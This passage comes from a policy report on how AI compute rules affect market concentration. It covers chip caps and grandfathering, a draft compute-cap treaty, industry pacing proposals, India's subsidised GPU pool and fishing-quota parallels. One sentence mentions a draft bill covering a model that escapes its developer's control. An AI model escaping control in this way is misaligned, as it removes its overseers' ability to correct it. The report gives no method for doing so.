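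Most of the evidence for this argument comes from federal security policy, especially the AI Diffusion Rule. The argument fits that rule well, because a company could buy chips in bulk only if it had a headquarters in an approved country or a certified, guarded data centre. The evidence includes no figures for the cost of domestic compliance.

The argument is much weaker for the state laws. The export rules required buyers above the threshold to get permission, which was easier for richer companies. The laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require extra work from developers above both thresholds and exempt those with less money. A public-interest laboratory that could not afford an outside evaluator doesn't need one under these laws.

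Such a laboratory is exempt only because it is too poor to train a frontier model, as Gupta and Reddie could point out. But the obstacle is the $88 million cost of the training run, which would remain if all three states repealed their laws, so this concentration predates the laws. The state duties add perhaps 1% to the costs of the smallest companies that owe them in full, and almost nothing to the costs of frontier developers with less revenue.

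Their point about access is stronger in Europe. A developer that can barely afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have to spend a serious part of its budget on the duties, and there is no revenue test to exempt it. If European developers with a few tens of millions to spend began to stop just short of 10<sup>25</sup>, that would be the kind of rationing by capital that Gupta and Reddie describe.

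The state laws also give incumbents influence over the standards, and exempting small firms doesn't change that. All three states require a large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Companies already at the frontier largely created those practices, so a challenger that grows past the thresholds has to explain how it incorporates standards written largely by its competitors. This may be harmless if the practices are sound, but it gives incumbents a reason to favour practices that are cheap for a company of their size.

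Gupta and Reddie would replace compute as the main test with direct tests of what a system can do, such as designing a toxic molecule or breaking into a computer. Anyone who wanted to deploy advanced capabilities would have to show that they did not materially increase the risk. This would cover dangerous small models, but also many small laboratories that currently have no obligations. Under their plan, public test facilities would bear part of the cost, though they concede that a central evaluator could favour developers with privileged access to it.

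An earlier defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treats capability tests as a supplement to a threshold rather than an alternative. A compute threshold helps small developers because they can work out before training, from the number of chips and hours they can afford, that they are exempt. With a capability test, they can find out only after they have built the model and someone has paid for the test.

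## Proposed licences and caps on the largest AI computing projects

The laws in Europe and in US states attach duties to large training runs but do not limit their size. Several proposals go further and would let governments refuse permission for a training run, cap its size, or control the supply of new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation in April 2026. Their effects on access can therefore only be predicted.

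A cap can burden the largest holder of computing power more than anyone else or protect its lead, depending on what the cap counts and whether existing owners have to give anything up.

### Three holders and a cap of 20,000 chips

Suppose three companies hold 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 chips of the same type, so the largest has 90% of the total. If a government caps each company at 20,000 chips and makes the largest surrender its excess, the largest company's share falls to 65%. The smallest company gains no chips, but its share rises from 0.9% to 3.2% because the total falls by 72%.

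The two rivals gain computing power only if someone sells them some of the 80,000 surrendered chips. Bringing both up to the cap would take 29,000 chips and leave each of the three companies with a third of their combined total. The other 51,000 would have to go to at least three new owners.

Governments have agreed to give up assets before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. If the US government took private chips, it would have to compensate the owners. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, 80,000 chips would cost $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion.

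It would be cheaper to let the largest company keep its chips and only stop holders from growing past 20,000. This grandfathering would leave the largest company with 71% of the chips even if both rivals reached the cap, and more if they didn't. The rivals might have done better without a cap. If they had grown to 60,000 and 20,000 chips, the largest company's share would have fallen to 56%.

| Rule | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Largest holder's share | HHI |
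|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, today | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 8,198 |
| Cap of 20,000, excess surrendered | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 65% | 5,213 |
| Cap of 20,000, grandfathered, rivals reach the cap | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 71% | 5,510 |
| Growth limit of 20% a year, after five years | 248,832 | 24,883 | 2,488 | 90% | 8,198 |

Grandfathering protects a company less as its old chips wear out, unless it may replace them. If replacement is allowed and the cap applies to the number of chips rather than their speed, the largest company could swap its 100,000 chips for ones 2.3 times as fast. It would then have the computing power of 230,000 old chips without breaking the cap.

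A limit on growth is the worst of these rules for small holders. If the limit is 20% a year and every company grows by that much, each company's share of the chips stays the same, but the gap in the number of chips keeps widening. Even if the largest company stopped growing, the smallest would need about 25 years to reach 100,000 chips. The rule would also need an exemption for new companies, which could not otherwise enter because 20% of zero is zero.

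### Trading permits and splitting companies

All of these results would change if companies could trade their permits. Suppose the government gives each of the three companies permits for 20,000 chips. The two smaller companies use permits for 11,000 chips between them and can sell the other 29,000. If the largest company buys them all, it can run 49,000 chips, or 82% of the permitted 60,000. The smaller companies receive money but give up the permits they would need to expand.

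The government could instead hand out the same 60,000 permits in proportion to existing holdings. The largest company would then start with about 54,000 and would owe its rivals nothing. The initial allocation therefore decides who gets paid, while trading moves the chips towards whoever values them most and can afford them. A limit on how many permits one company may buy would keep trading from undoing the cap. (Fisheries have used tradable quotas for years, so there are measurements of how far such permits concentrate.)

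Using subsidiaries is a cheaper way to get around a cap. If the cap applies to each subsidiary separately, the largest company can divide its 100,000 chips among five of them and keep its 90% share. The two smaller companies gain nothing from this because they are already below the cap. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem for small orders by counting chips per ultimate parent company. A rule could also count chips that work together, regardless of who owns them.

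### A draft treaty that caps training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans until they know how to make it safe. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The institute's draft of November 2025 works out such a ban in detail:

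- It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the US state laws.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval, and smaller ones need none.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days.
- The United States and China lead the coalition that runs the scheme, and each can veto its decisions.

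The draft's chip rules do not limit how many chips a company may own. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, and owners can sell chips within and between member countries with approval presumed. In the three-holder example, the largest company would keep its 90% share.

However, the largest company would lose its advantage in the size of a single model. At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup>, but the treaty would forbid such a run. The largest company could still train a hundred permitted models in the time the smallest trained one, provided the inspectors approved them all. It could also serve a hundred times as many customers.

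The draft treaty would in effect grandfather existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They could keep running these models and train each one further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, while a newcomer could not build anything as large. The newcomer could hardly make up the difference with better algorithms, because the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Many of the existing models are open for anyone to download, which helps newcomers. But a company with a better closed model would be safe from new competitors for as long as the treaty lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

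### What small laboratories would have to do

The draft's approval procedure is a demanding form of licensing. A developer must report all its training code and give supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

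This procedure starts at very low spending. At an estimated $88 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations costs about $9,000 and one of 10<sup>24</sup> about $900,000. A university that wanted to spend $20,000 on a training run would need the same two signatures as Google. The United States and China would fund the coalition's regular budget, so the university might not have to pay for the inspection, but it would still have to prepare the documents and wait.

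The rule on clusters could also be hardest on the smallest owners it covers. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, count as a covered cluster. Their owner might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be a great burden, because many developers already rent their chips in the cloud. That is reasonable for most work, but a laboratory that bought its own servers to protect patient data may disagree.

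Supervision built into the chip could spread the burden more evenly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with an added security processor that can prove how they have been used. They suggest the idea could still be workable even if it added 10% to the chip's price. This cost would apply to each chip, so a laboratory would pay the same extra amount per chip as Google. But these chips are not yet on sale. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use.

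Political agreement on such limits is even further off. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed pacing AI development, but he conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

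### Permission for frontier models

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, does not cap the size of AI computing projects. It would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and meet a further test, such as AI revenue above $500 million, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

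A draft bill based on the framework would make it hard to block a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model.

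A true licence would require a developer to get approval before starting, whereas this bill lets it go ahead unless the government wins in court. As with the Malaysian operator's order, waiting for approval would be hardest on a small company, which has fewer other uses for the chips it has reserved.

Amodei's later outline, of 30 November 2026, comes closer to a licence. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, require independent tests, and let the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If this rule applied to every developer, their relative positions would stay the same, and the leader could keep working with its previous model. If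 it applied only to the most advanced models, followers could gain up to 90 days on the leader.

Governments could also license the chips themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a chip with a digital certificate that the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops. A regulator could then restrict the largest owner as easily as the smallest, without visiting its data centre. This would also give the regulator, or anyone who broke into its systems, power over every company that owns such chips. The paper suggests that such licensing may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

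### A reserve that buys new chips

The same paper proposes a "compute reserve", which would control the pace of AI development through the supply of chips. One or more governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips from manufacturers at market price. They would then resell the chips or rent out their computing power, releasing more when AI seemed safe and less when it did not. The paper compares this to an oil reserve or a central bank's control of the money supply.

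In one example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it finds that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it fills only half of every recent chip order. It buys the other half and holds those chips for at least six months, during which it can rent them out for uses such as graphics or less risky AI projects.

Filling half of every order, like a proportional cut to Nvidia's Chinese orders, would give the most chips to whoever ordered the most. Suppose the three companies order 60,000, 6,000 and 600 chips. Receiving half brings their totals to 130,000, 13,000 and 1,300, and the largest still has 90% of their combined chips. If the reserve instead divided the same 33,300 chips equally, the largest company's share would fall to 77% and the smallest company's would rise to 8%. But the smallest would need at least $333 million to buy its chips, so renting would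 be more useful to a company of that size than an equal right to buy.

The 50% rule would also slow a challenger. If the middle company ordered 90,000 chips to catch up with the largest, it would receive 45,000 and remain at little more than half the leader's size. Buyers would have the same reason as Nvidia's Chinese customers to order more than they need.

The reserve would leave companies the chips they already own, which is another form of grandfathering. Those chips would become more valuable because, according to the paper, the reserve's purchases would probably raise the price of compute. The governments running the reserve would also need a great deal of capital, and the stored chips would lose value as faster ones appeared.

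A simpler scheme would limit how many AI chips manufacturers could make each year. The paper warns that this would also raise prices and hurt those who already struggle to afford compute. The government could influence who received the chips only by pricing some buyers out, whereas a reserve could at least set aside some of its stock for small users.

### A few facilities, many users

Suppose the reserve owns 30,000 chips and rents 300 to each of 100 laboratories. The HHI is 10,000 when measured by owner but 100 when measured by user. The ownership figure would suggest a monopoly, even though every laboratory has the same amount of computing power.

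Private cloud companies already work in a similar way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that compute providers are concentrated but typically serve several AI firms each, and argues that regulating through them could reduce the regulatory burden. A start-up that rents from a supervised facility might not have to deal with inspectors, which is an advantage over requiring every small owner to run a certified site.

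Users would be treated equally only as long as the facility's terms lasted. If a government approved three facilities, they could raise their prices together or give the shortest waits to their largest customers. A laboratory that had moved its servers into one of them under the treaty would still own the chips, but it would depend on the operator, possibly a competitor, for power, repairs and a network connection. Approval would protect small users better if it required facilities to accept customers on published terms and explain any refusal.

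### Caps on research, proposed in 2026

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, with independent auditors checking, and use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers or for safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by a year. They don't expect this to be enough and want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable policy.

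Every company faces the same 15% cap, so the three companies may use 15,000, 1,500 and 150 chips for research. If they all used the same proportion for research before, the cap leaves their relative positions unchanged. But a smaller competitor usually has fewer customers and uses a larger share of its compute for research. Suppose the largest company used 40% of its chips for research and the middle one used 90%. The largest then had 40,000 research chips to the middle company's 9,000, or 4.4 times as many, and the cap raises that ratio to ten.

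Exempting the challenger would reverse this effect. The challenger would keep its 9,000 research chips, and the leader's 15,000 would be 1.7 times as many. Dean and Larsen (2026) published a longer version under the same title, with an appendix on how to confine the cap to companies at the frontier. They also argue that auditors could limit errors in the disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

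*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, describes a stricter option in which companies would have to spend all their compute on running finished models during a temporary pause. Research would stop for everyone. Companies with good models could keep selling them, but a start-up still training its first model would have nothing to sell.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed that developers agree on common limits. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he did not name an initial limit. It is therefore impossible to tell which developers the limits would restrain.

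### Whether caps restrain the leaders or protect them

Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty would prevent a concentration of power much worse than any it might create. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, they write, control "would rest with perhaps 1-10 individuals". A ban on large training runs stops the companies closest to building one and restricts a university with 1,000 chips much less. The arithmetic supports their argument on the size of new models.

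Critics worry about who would administer such limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may try to "wield the power of the state for their own ends". In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considers a central government regulator a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He adds that as the technology advances, a fixed threshold eventually covers "smaller firms that might lack the ability to comply".

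Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control over chips and researchers, but reply that shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency "would reduce these risks", and that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". This reply depends heavily on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who doubts that it will arrive soon is being asked to accept a definite concentration of authority now to avoid one that may never happen. The reply is also less reassuring for countries other than the United States and China, because developers in those countries would need consent from both the US and Chinese governments for a $20,000 training run.

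Ball would give up on complete control and aim for "a modicum of order". Competing private bodies, authorised by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect those developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Small firms would not have to choose between complying and closing, but any that could not afford certification would compete against rivals with legal protection. The largest companies could also stay outside the scheme and train whatever they liked, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

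Ball's objection to fixed thresholds applies more to the treaty's approval requirement at 10<sup>22</sup> operations than to its ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. Over time, more small developers will reach the lower threshold and need approval. The ban applies to every developer, however large its compliance department.

The leading companies' proposals are some evidence that an absolute cap would hurt them most. Anthropic's framework would let it train a model of any size that passed the tests, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also has a reason unrelated to market share, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Truthout reports that under the draft bill, AI companies might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models. If small developers ever had to go through the same evaluators, they would have good reason to ask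 whether their competitors were paying those salaries.

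## Public computing power shared out by open application

Besides using caps and licences to restrain the largest AI projects, governments can help small users directly by lending them public machines or paying part of the rent on private ones. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union through its AI Factories, and India through the IndiaAI Mission. Applicants of the same kind face the same entry conditions, but a few can still end up with most of the chips. In India's early allocations, one start-up received about 93%.

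### Lending machines or paying the rent

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, groups public schemes by how the government supplies the computing power. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking behind the AI Factories, was founded in 2018 and pools European money in large shared supercomputers for AI and other sciences. The NAIRR pilot is built for AI, brings in technology companies as partners and emphasises open science. India's government mostly subsidises the rent on chips that private cloud companies own.

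Most public schemes primarily serve researchers, and the choice of machine can exclude some of them before they apply. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer has no AI chips, so it is poorly suited to AI research. A cluster built for huge training runs also suits many researchers poorly, because many need only a few chips and some lack the software skills to use many at once. If its operator set a minimum job size to keep the machine busy, a laboratory with a small dataset could not apply.

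### India's pool of rented chips

The IndiaAI Mission is the most useful case for studying access because its prices, entry conditions and largest grants are documented. It has a five-year budget of 104 billion rupees (about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar). Cloud companies bid to supply chips, and approved users rent them at the lowest price offered. Fourteen companies have won bids, including Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

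The first round brought in 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. These two types provide the equivalent of 14,376 H100s, since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. By June 2026 the pool had passed 45,000 chips, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. If the average chip matched an H100, the pool would be slightly smaller than the quota of 49,900 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India. The pool's actual computing power is uncertain because it mixes slower and faster chips.

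The personal website veda.ng found from the official tender results that the advertised price of 65 rupees an hour applies only to some entry-level chips. An H100 costs 153 rupees an hour on demand, or 134 by the month. The government pays 40% of an eligible user's bill, according to a parliamentary reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025). An eligible user would therefore pay 80 to 92 rupees, or about a dollar, an hour for an H100.

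### Conditions that add up

According to IndiaAI, a researcher can qualify with an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. Most professors can easily meet one of these criteria, but it is harder for someone who has just finished a doctorate. Students have separate routes. The conditions for companies include official recognition as a start-up, experience in AI, and either 5 million rupees ($56,000) in annual revenue or 10 million in funding, though some companies may not have to meet all of them.

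IndiaAI requires applicants to submit a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimated bill. It automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours, which is eight chips running for about 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Approval lapses if users don't start within 30 days.

The automatic approval helps small users. The 40% subsidy helps them less, because a laboratory that cannot pay the other 60% gets nothing. For 5,000 H100-hours at 140 rupees each, a user would pay 420,000 rupees, or about $4,700. The subsidy also grows with the bill, so users who can spend more receive more public money.

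Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, warned that a first-come-first-served system could favour institutions that already know how to write proposals (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). He would give researchers in fields such as safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork.

Small advantages at each stage of an application can multiply. Suppose applicants need a track record, matching funds, engineers who can run the chips and a project large enough to interest a committee. If a well-equipped applicant has an 80% chance of passing each test and a small one has 50%, their chances of passing all four are 41% and 6%. The well-equipped applicant is only 1.6 times as likely to pass any one test, but 6.6 times as likely to get the chips. (The gap would be narrower if the applicants who passed one test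 also tended to pass the others.)

### Sarvam AI's early share

According to figures from around mid-2025, Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages, received by far the largest early grant.

| Recipient | Chips allocated | Share | Subsidy (million rupees) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 4,096 | 93% | 987 | 88% |
| Everyone else | 327 | 7% | 132 | 12% |
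| Total | 4,423 | 100% | 1,119 | 100% |

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the subsidy figures and Sarvam's chip count. The total of 4,423 chips is less certain, because it comes from *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, an article reposted on a phone maker's forum. The same article lists a government user with more than 110 million rupees in subsidies. If that is right, two recipients received about 98% of the money. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration for the chips is about 8,600, close to the 10,000 it would be if one recipient held them all.

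Most of the 93% comes from the government openly favouring one applicant, not from the portal's entry conditions. The ministry had chosen Sarvam as the first start-up to build an Indian foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The matching requirement still mattered, because Sarvam's 60% share of its 2.47 billion rupee bill was about $16 million, which few Indian start-ups could have paid.

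By mid-2025, Sarvam's supplier, Yotta, had commissioned only 1,504 of the chips allocated to Sarvam, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Even if everyone else had already received their full allocation, Sarvam would have had 82% of the chips in operation.

### A new largest recipient

In September 2025 the government awarded 9.9 billion rupees to BharatGen, a state-backed project whose principal investigator is at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. This was ten times Sarvam's subsidy and 66% of a 15-billion-rupee allocation, according to a press release in The Tribune. Business Today (2025) reported that BharatGen planned to spend most of the money on computing power and less than a quarter on staff, so the award is not directly comparable with a subsidy for chips alone.

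By May 2026 the total subsidy had reached 13.3 billion rupees, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. If Sarvam received no further subsidy, its share fell from 88% to about 7%. That would not necessarily mean that small users had gained, because BharatGen alone accounts for 75% of the total if its whole award is included.

The number of recipients grew. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for foundation models and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with 9.3 million chip-hours between them, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to run four or five chips for a year. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would provide 17.9 million hours in six months, so the 9.3 million probably leaves out some of the large awards. If so, the 237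 projects together received about half as much computing time as Sarvam's grant provided for.

Accounts of the later subsidies conflict. Outlook Business reported that model builders would get a 100% subsidy and other users 40%. But Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar wrote in November 2026 that around 20 start-ups had received a 40% discount, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU*. A full subsidy would remove the need for matching funds, but only for companies the government had picked.

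Private investment is about as concentrated as the early grants. Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that Indian-language AI start-ups received in 2026 (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). The grant may have attracted investors, or officials and investors may have chosen Sarvam for the same reasons.

### Chips without users

More than half of India's subsidised chips seem to have been idle. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the portal had just over 300 users and 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, reported that 12,638 of 33,099 chips were assigned and 7,418 were in use. The two counts may use different dates or definitions. In October a senior official told Business Standard that demand in India was too low.

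Sarvam's grant probably did not keep many small applicants out, because so many chips were idle. It may have done so in 2025, when suppliers were still installing H100s. The budget had not run out either, since IndiaAI had received only 4% of the Mission's planned money by February 2026.

Takshashila argues that the subsidy replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Start-ups save money but lose time to eligibility checks and approvals. Some may also have needed a different kind of support. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that more than 60% of the start-ups requesting chips wanted to run models, not train them. He also said that a seven-day lease limit made it risky to adapt a model. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* reports that in November 2026 the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said support had so far covered training and the government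 was working on a scheme for running models.

Takshashila proposes giving users vouchers to spend at any cloud company that meets open technical standards, on condition that the users publish the resulting models and data. This would spare them much of the waiting, but if Amazon and Microsoft qualified, more public money could go to companies that already own much of the world's computing power.

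### One large model or thousands of small projects

Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, wants India to concentrate its subsidised chips on "a few deserving players", because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. Subbarao would start with small allocations and give start-ups more once they had shown results. Both offer opinions, without data on what large and small grants have produced.

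The table shows what 17.9 million H100-hours could do if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. The figures for the two Indian models use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data.

| Use of the chips | Number of projects | Operations in each |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Models like Socket AI's EKA-1 (26 billion parameters) | about 44 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
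| Models like BharatGen's Param-1 (2.9 billion parameters) | about 590 | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Projects of 5,000 chip-hours | about 3,600 | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

These are upper limits, because developers also need chips for experiments and failed runs. With 16-bit arithmetic, the figure in the first row would be about half as large, and the number of models in each of the next two rows would halve.

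The case for concentrating computing power is strongest for work that cannot be divided, such as training Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam released the model openly in February 2026, so small companies can adapt it without paying for the original training. But they could already adapt open Chinese models, which Sarvam also offers to customers. If Sarvam's model performs as well as the company claims, the grant's added benefits are therefore better Indian-language ability and less dependence on foreign developers.

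If "competitive" means matching OpenAI, a company given all of India's public chips would still fall far short. OpenAI used about 425 times as much computing power in December 2025 as Sarvam's 4,096 chips provide.

Many small grants let researchers try more ideas, and one failure wastes little computing power. Davies and Vipra see a role for governments in funding researchers and smaller businesses, because the companies that dominate AI may neglect research that could lead to scientific breakthroughs. However, making many small grants requires many good projects, and India, which has approved only 237, could not quickly have found 3,600.

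A large grant can also go to many people at once. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration, trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. Such a grant provides enough chips for one large model without giving a single company control of it.

### Too small to change who owns the world's chips

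If India's 45,000 chips matched an H100 on average, they would equal 0.9% of Google's computing power at the end of 2025 and 0.2% of the world total. Adding that many chips to the world's stock would lower the five hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 70.8%. Lowering it by a full percentage point would take roughly 290,000 H100s. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, they would cost $9 billion to $11 billion, or seven to ten times the Mission's whole budget.

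Even this comparison makes India's scheme look better than it is, because private companies own the chips in the pool. The government has ordered its own system for a data centre in Delhi. It would perform about 1.1 quintillion operations per second, equivalent to about 560 H100s if that figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

Public schemes can help small users much more than they can change how chips are distributed worldwide. Eight H100s for 26 days may determine whether a university group can do a project at all, but that amount of computing power is negligible for Google.

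### Subsidies that end up with incumbents

Davies and Vipra warn that subsidising access to commercial providers risks "simply subsidising incumbent companies". According to their interviewees, a government can end up paying unnecessarily for deals between large domestic companies that train models and large foreign hardware suppliers. Companies may also train models on public machines and keep all the value.

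In India's latest bidding round, the government will reassure suppliers by buying five years of computing time on 10,000 new chips, which it will pass on to users as they apply. If it bought every hour, that would be 438 million hours, or 47 times the total that the 237 projects had received by August. At the earlier average price of 115 rupees an hour, this would cost 50 billion rupees, more than the Mission's compute budget of 46 billion. The government may well buy less, but it would pay suppliers such as Jio for whatever it bought, even if no start-up used the chips.

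Davies and Vipra suggest five safeguards:

- Independent bodies should help to allocate resources by published criteria, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies.
- Public buyers should avoid dependence on one supplier and could set aside some capacity to test smaller firms' hardware.
- Users might have to publish their findings and share trained models, while remaining free to sell products based on them.
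- Small organisations should get technical help, training and credits for trial projects as well as chips.
- Competition authorities should act against concentration directly, for example by requiring fair access to CUDA, the software that Nvidia's chips depend on.

India has taken some steps to recover value for the public. Besides Sarvam's open release, the government may acquire 1 to 2% of the company in return for its support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million. The public could make a profit, but the stake would not give other start-ups access to chips.

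Technical support and simpler approval would probably help small applicants more than the 10,000 new chips, as long as so many existing chips are unused.

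## What uniform rules did to concentration in fishing, mobile spectrum and online privacy

Most compute rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on who holds chips. The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas and has applied its rule on remote access only since 19 November. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. Researchers have had much longer to study uniform rules in other industries. Iceland has let fishing companies trade catch quotas freely since 1991, the United States capped each mobile carrier's radio spectrum until 2003, and the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018.

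Each government applied its rule everywhere at once, so there is no clean comparison group. The evidence mostly shows what changed afterwards, and other causes may explain part of the change.

### How Iceland handed out its fish

Iceland's government sets a total catch for each species every year, and a quota entitles its holder to a fixed percentage of that total. From 1984 to 1990, vessels received quotas for cod and similar species according to their catches in 1980 to 1983, as ICSF's *Iceland : Individual Transferable Quotas* describes. The formula was the same for every vessel, but anyone without a catch record from those years received no initial quota. Owners could not normally split a quota or move it permanently off a vessel. The municipal council and local unions had to approve any transfer that reduced the municipality's total quota, and sales were rare.

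The smallest boats needed no quota in the first years. *Mapping the geographical consolidation of fishing activities in Iceland* (Edvardsson, Păstrăv and Benediktsson, 2018) reports that many fishermen switched to them to escape the limits, which partly explains why the fleet's capacity did not fall. In 1991 the government brought small boats into the system and let all holders sell their quotas.

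The ten largest companies held 24% of all quota that year, with each species weighted by its value relative to cod. Thirty-five years later the ten largest hold 57.7% and the twenty largest 76.8%, according to Matís' *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*.

Seven years of quotas based on past catch, with little trading, had left holdings fairly dispersed. Most of the concentration came after 1991, so trading is the obvious cause, though probably not the only one. Matís also points to better ships and processing machinery, which only larger companies could afford. New Zealand also adopted tradable quotas early, and its 20 largest firms owned between 80% and 99% of the quotas in its various fisheries in 2006, according to research that Edvardsson and colleagues cite. This similar outcome makes it less likely that the pattern in Iceland was a coincidence, but neither country shows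 what would have happened without trading.

### Fewer boats and fewer ways in

The system was meant to cause some of this consolidation. There had been too many boats for the available fish, so an extra boat mostly caught fish that another would have caught anyway. Tradable quotas let inefficient owners sell their quotas and leave the industry with some money. Over ten years the fleet shrank by 900 vessels, or 35%, while its total tonnage stayed roughly the same, so the average vessel must have become about 50% larger. The sector's efficiency improved but then levelled off well below its estimated potential, according to *Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (Byrne, 2021).

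Some harbours lost most of their quota when local owners sold it to companies elsewhere. The owners were paid, but the deckhands and fish-plant workers who depended on their boats lost access and had no quota to sell. Edvardsson and colleagues found that landings of both bottom-dwelling and open-sea fish at 83 harbours became more geographically concentrated between 1982 and 2014. Newcomers have to buy or lease rights that the first holders received because of their catch history. *Icelandic fisheries* finds that the system has benefited the national economy as a whole, and that large-vessel owners generally support it while most small-boat owners oppose it.

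The government later reopened some routes into fishing by creating a coastal fleet that works under limits on fishing effort instead of quotas, and by setting aside a rural quota to allocate to struggling communities. Taking back all the quotas and starting again would be harder, because many current holders bought theirs and would lose the money they paid. Byrne estimates that 25 years after free trading began, this may have been only a partial obstacle.

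### A ceiling of 12%

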